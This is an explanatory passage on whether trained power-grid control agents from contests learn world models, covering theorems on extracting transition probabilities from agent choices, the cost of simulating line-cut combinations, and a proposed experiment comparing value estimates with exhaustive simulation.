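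The analyst can extract a probability from the agent by offering it pairs of incompatible goals. For example, to learn how often a certain switch causes an overload, she asks the agent to make the switch ten times and to aim for either at most *k* overloads or more than *k*. She repeats this for different values of *k*. If the true probability is 30%, a competent agent will choose more than *k* when *k* is 0 or 1, and at most *k* when *k* is 5 or 6. Its choice changes when *k* is close to 3, so she estimates the probability at about 3 in 10, or 30%.

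For an agent that handles goals with up to *n* steps and fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent, the error in a transition probability *P* is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, a probability of 30% can be recovered to within about 7 percentage points. The margin for a probability of 1% is 1.5 points, so it could be recovered as zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent may never have learned about some rare transitions. On a grid, these might include the cascade that occasionally follows a switching action that usually works.

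The method was tested on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The extracted models were accurate on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But unlike the contest agents, these agents had learned from data in which actions were chosen at random, so they had seen bad actions as often as good ones.

A contest agent also fails the conditions in more basic ways. It has one goal and cannot accept another, so an analyst cannot offer it a choice between two. That goal is long enough, since surviving a week could count as a single goal with 2,016 steps, but the proof needs many different goals. In the 20-state environment, testing every transition 50 times would take about 100,000 questions.

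The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. A blackout ends the episode, so nobody could ask an agent to make a fatal switch ten times and count the results. Treating the start of the next episode as the state that follows a blackout could solve this. The theorem further requires the agent to observe everything relevant, but a contest agent doesn't see future demand or the opponent's next move.

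Most contest agents contain a predictive model of the grid in the sense that they call the simulate function. Zetto and colleagues' agent did well by searching with the simulator, without learned guidance. If someone rebuilt a contest agent to accept many goals, it might meet them through the same kind of search. An analyst who then extracted a model from its choices would recover the simulator's equations, which wouldn't show that the agent had learned anything from training.

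### How much one goal reveals

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) covers agents closer to those in the contests. It extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and do well only on average. It proves a weaker result for agents with incomplete information, whose memory must distinguish situations that call for clearly different predictions. An analyst may still be unable to recover the environment's true transition probabilities.

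Nayebi's proof starts from a choice between two options. If they succeed with probabilities *u* and *v*, and the agent picks the worse one a fraction *w* of the time, its relative loss is *w* · |*u* − *v*| / max(*u*, *v*). With success rates of 80% and 20%, an agent that loses no more than 3% can be wrong at most 4% of the time. With rates of 50% and 49%, it could be wrong every time and lose only 2%. A good score therefore proves that an agent knows the differences that would lower its score if it got them wrong. In the five-action example, getting the order of actions 3, 4 and 5 wrong doesn't lower the score as long as the agent takes action 1. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent learns distinctions its goals never test.

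Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an observer can learn from the best policy for a single goal. They assume the observer starts out knowing nothing about the environment, so each of the *m*ⁿ possible policies for *n* states and *m* actions is equally likely to be the best. Learning which one is best therefore gives *n* log₂ *m* bits of information. For an environment with 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full model of the environment has 1,900 independent probabilities.

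None of those bits concern how the actions the policy rejects rank against each other. This follows from a symmetry in Harwood and colleagues' proof. If two rejected actions swapped their effects, the policy would still be the best one, and the observer would have considered the swapped environment just as likely as the original. The observer therefore can't tell from the policy which of the two is worse. With five actions, identifying the best one takes 2.3 bits per state, while ranking all five would take 6.9.

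However, an engineer who already knows how power divides among lines can guess that B–C is under strain after seeing an agent repeatedly open A–B. The calculation also covers only perfect policies with no randomness and no memory. Richens and colleagues point out that their method can underestimate what an agent knows, and that examining its neural network might reveal more. In the five-action example, for instance, the agent's behaviour reveals only which value estimate is highest.

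### What a simulator already provides

Even if some agents know where a grid fails, a sceptic can ask why that matters, since anyone with the grid model can simulate every cut without a trained agent. Harmful configurations are also not hard to find. Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues count about 1.4 billion busbar arrangements on the 14-substation grid, each of which can be combined with any set of open and closed lines, and say that most of the resulting configurations are unworkable.

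This reply is convincing for single cuts and less so for combinations. Suppose one power-flow calculation takes a hundredth of a second. On the largest contest grid, with 186 lines, checking every set of simultaneous cuts in one state would take this long:

| Lines cut together | Combinations | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 17,205 | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 1,055,240 | 3 hours |
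| 4 | 48,277,230 | 6 days |

The simulated grid changes every five minutes. One processor can check every pair of cuts in that time, but not every triple. The calculations are independent, so about 36 processors could check the triples too. The sceptic's opponents can therefore argue that there are too many combinations to check only when there are about four or more cuts.

Accounting for time makes the search much larger, because the analyst has to run the grid forward to see whether the controller repairs the damage. Testing all 186 lines one at a time, each to the end of a week, takes up to 374,976 simulated steps, and testing every pair takes up to nearly 35 million.

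A trained agent could save most of this work. If it can accurately estimate how long it will survive from any state, the analyst needs only one power-flow calculation and one estimate for each cut, which replaces up to 2,016 steps with one. The estimate would also reflect failures that develop over hours, which a single power-flow calculation misses.

The saving depends on accurate value estimates, which the agents have so far lacked. Dmitruka and Freivalds' policy predicted its future reward poorly, and enliteAI's agent did better without a learned value function. So the sceptic is probably right about the contest agents, though better estimates could change this.

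### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could test this directly on a published grid. They would need a trained controller that estimates the value of each state, and a large sample of states from different hours and seasons. In each state, they would simulate the loss of every line and rank the lines in three ways:

- by value, using the controller's own estimate for the state after the cut
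- by loading, using the highest ρ right after the cut
- by survival, running the grid to the end of the episode with the controller in charge

The survival ranking comes from exhaustive simulation, so it is the standard for judging the value and loading rankings. If the value ranking matches it more closely than the loading ranking does, the controller has learned something about the grid's weak points that a single calculation cannot reveal. If the loading ranking matches it at least as well, the controller adds nothing for this purpose.

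A good result could still come from general experience that any neural network would pick up, so the researchers should also train a small model directly on simulated cuts, with the same computing time, for comparison. They should include lines that no opponent cut during training, because an agent that ranks only the familiar targets correctly has learned which lines the opponent tends to cut. Repeating the test with pairs of cuts would show whether the agent saves computing time when there are many more cases to simulate.

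For controllers without value estimates, researchers would need a probe, a small model trained to predict which lines are critical from the activity inside the controller's network. Richens and colleagues caution that a successful probe doesn't show whether the knowledge was in the agent or in the probe. Running the same probe on an untrained network would help to separate the two. A stronger test is to alter what the probe finds and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Richens and Everitt describe such a test by Li and colleagues on a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. The network had formed an internal picture of the board, and when the researchers changed that picture, the network's predictions changed accordingly.

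No published experiment appears to extract critical lines from a trained grid controller and compare them with exhaustive simulation. The closest is *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, whose models predicted with 87% accuracy whether a controller was about to lose the grid. The significance of that figure depends on the mix of cases, since a model that always gave the more common answer would also be right much of the time. The models also used the state of the grid, not the controllers' networks, so they could have done just as well if the controllers had learned nothing about where they would fail.
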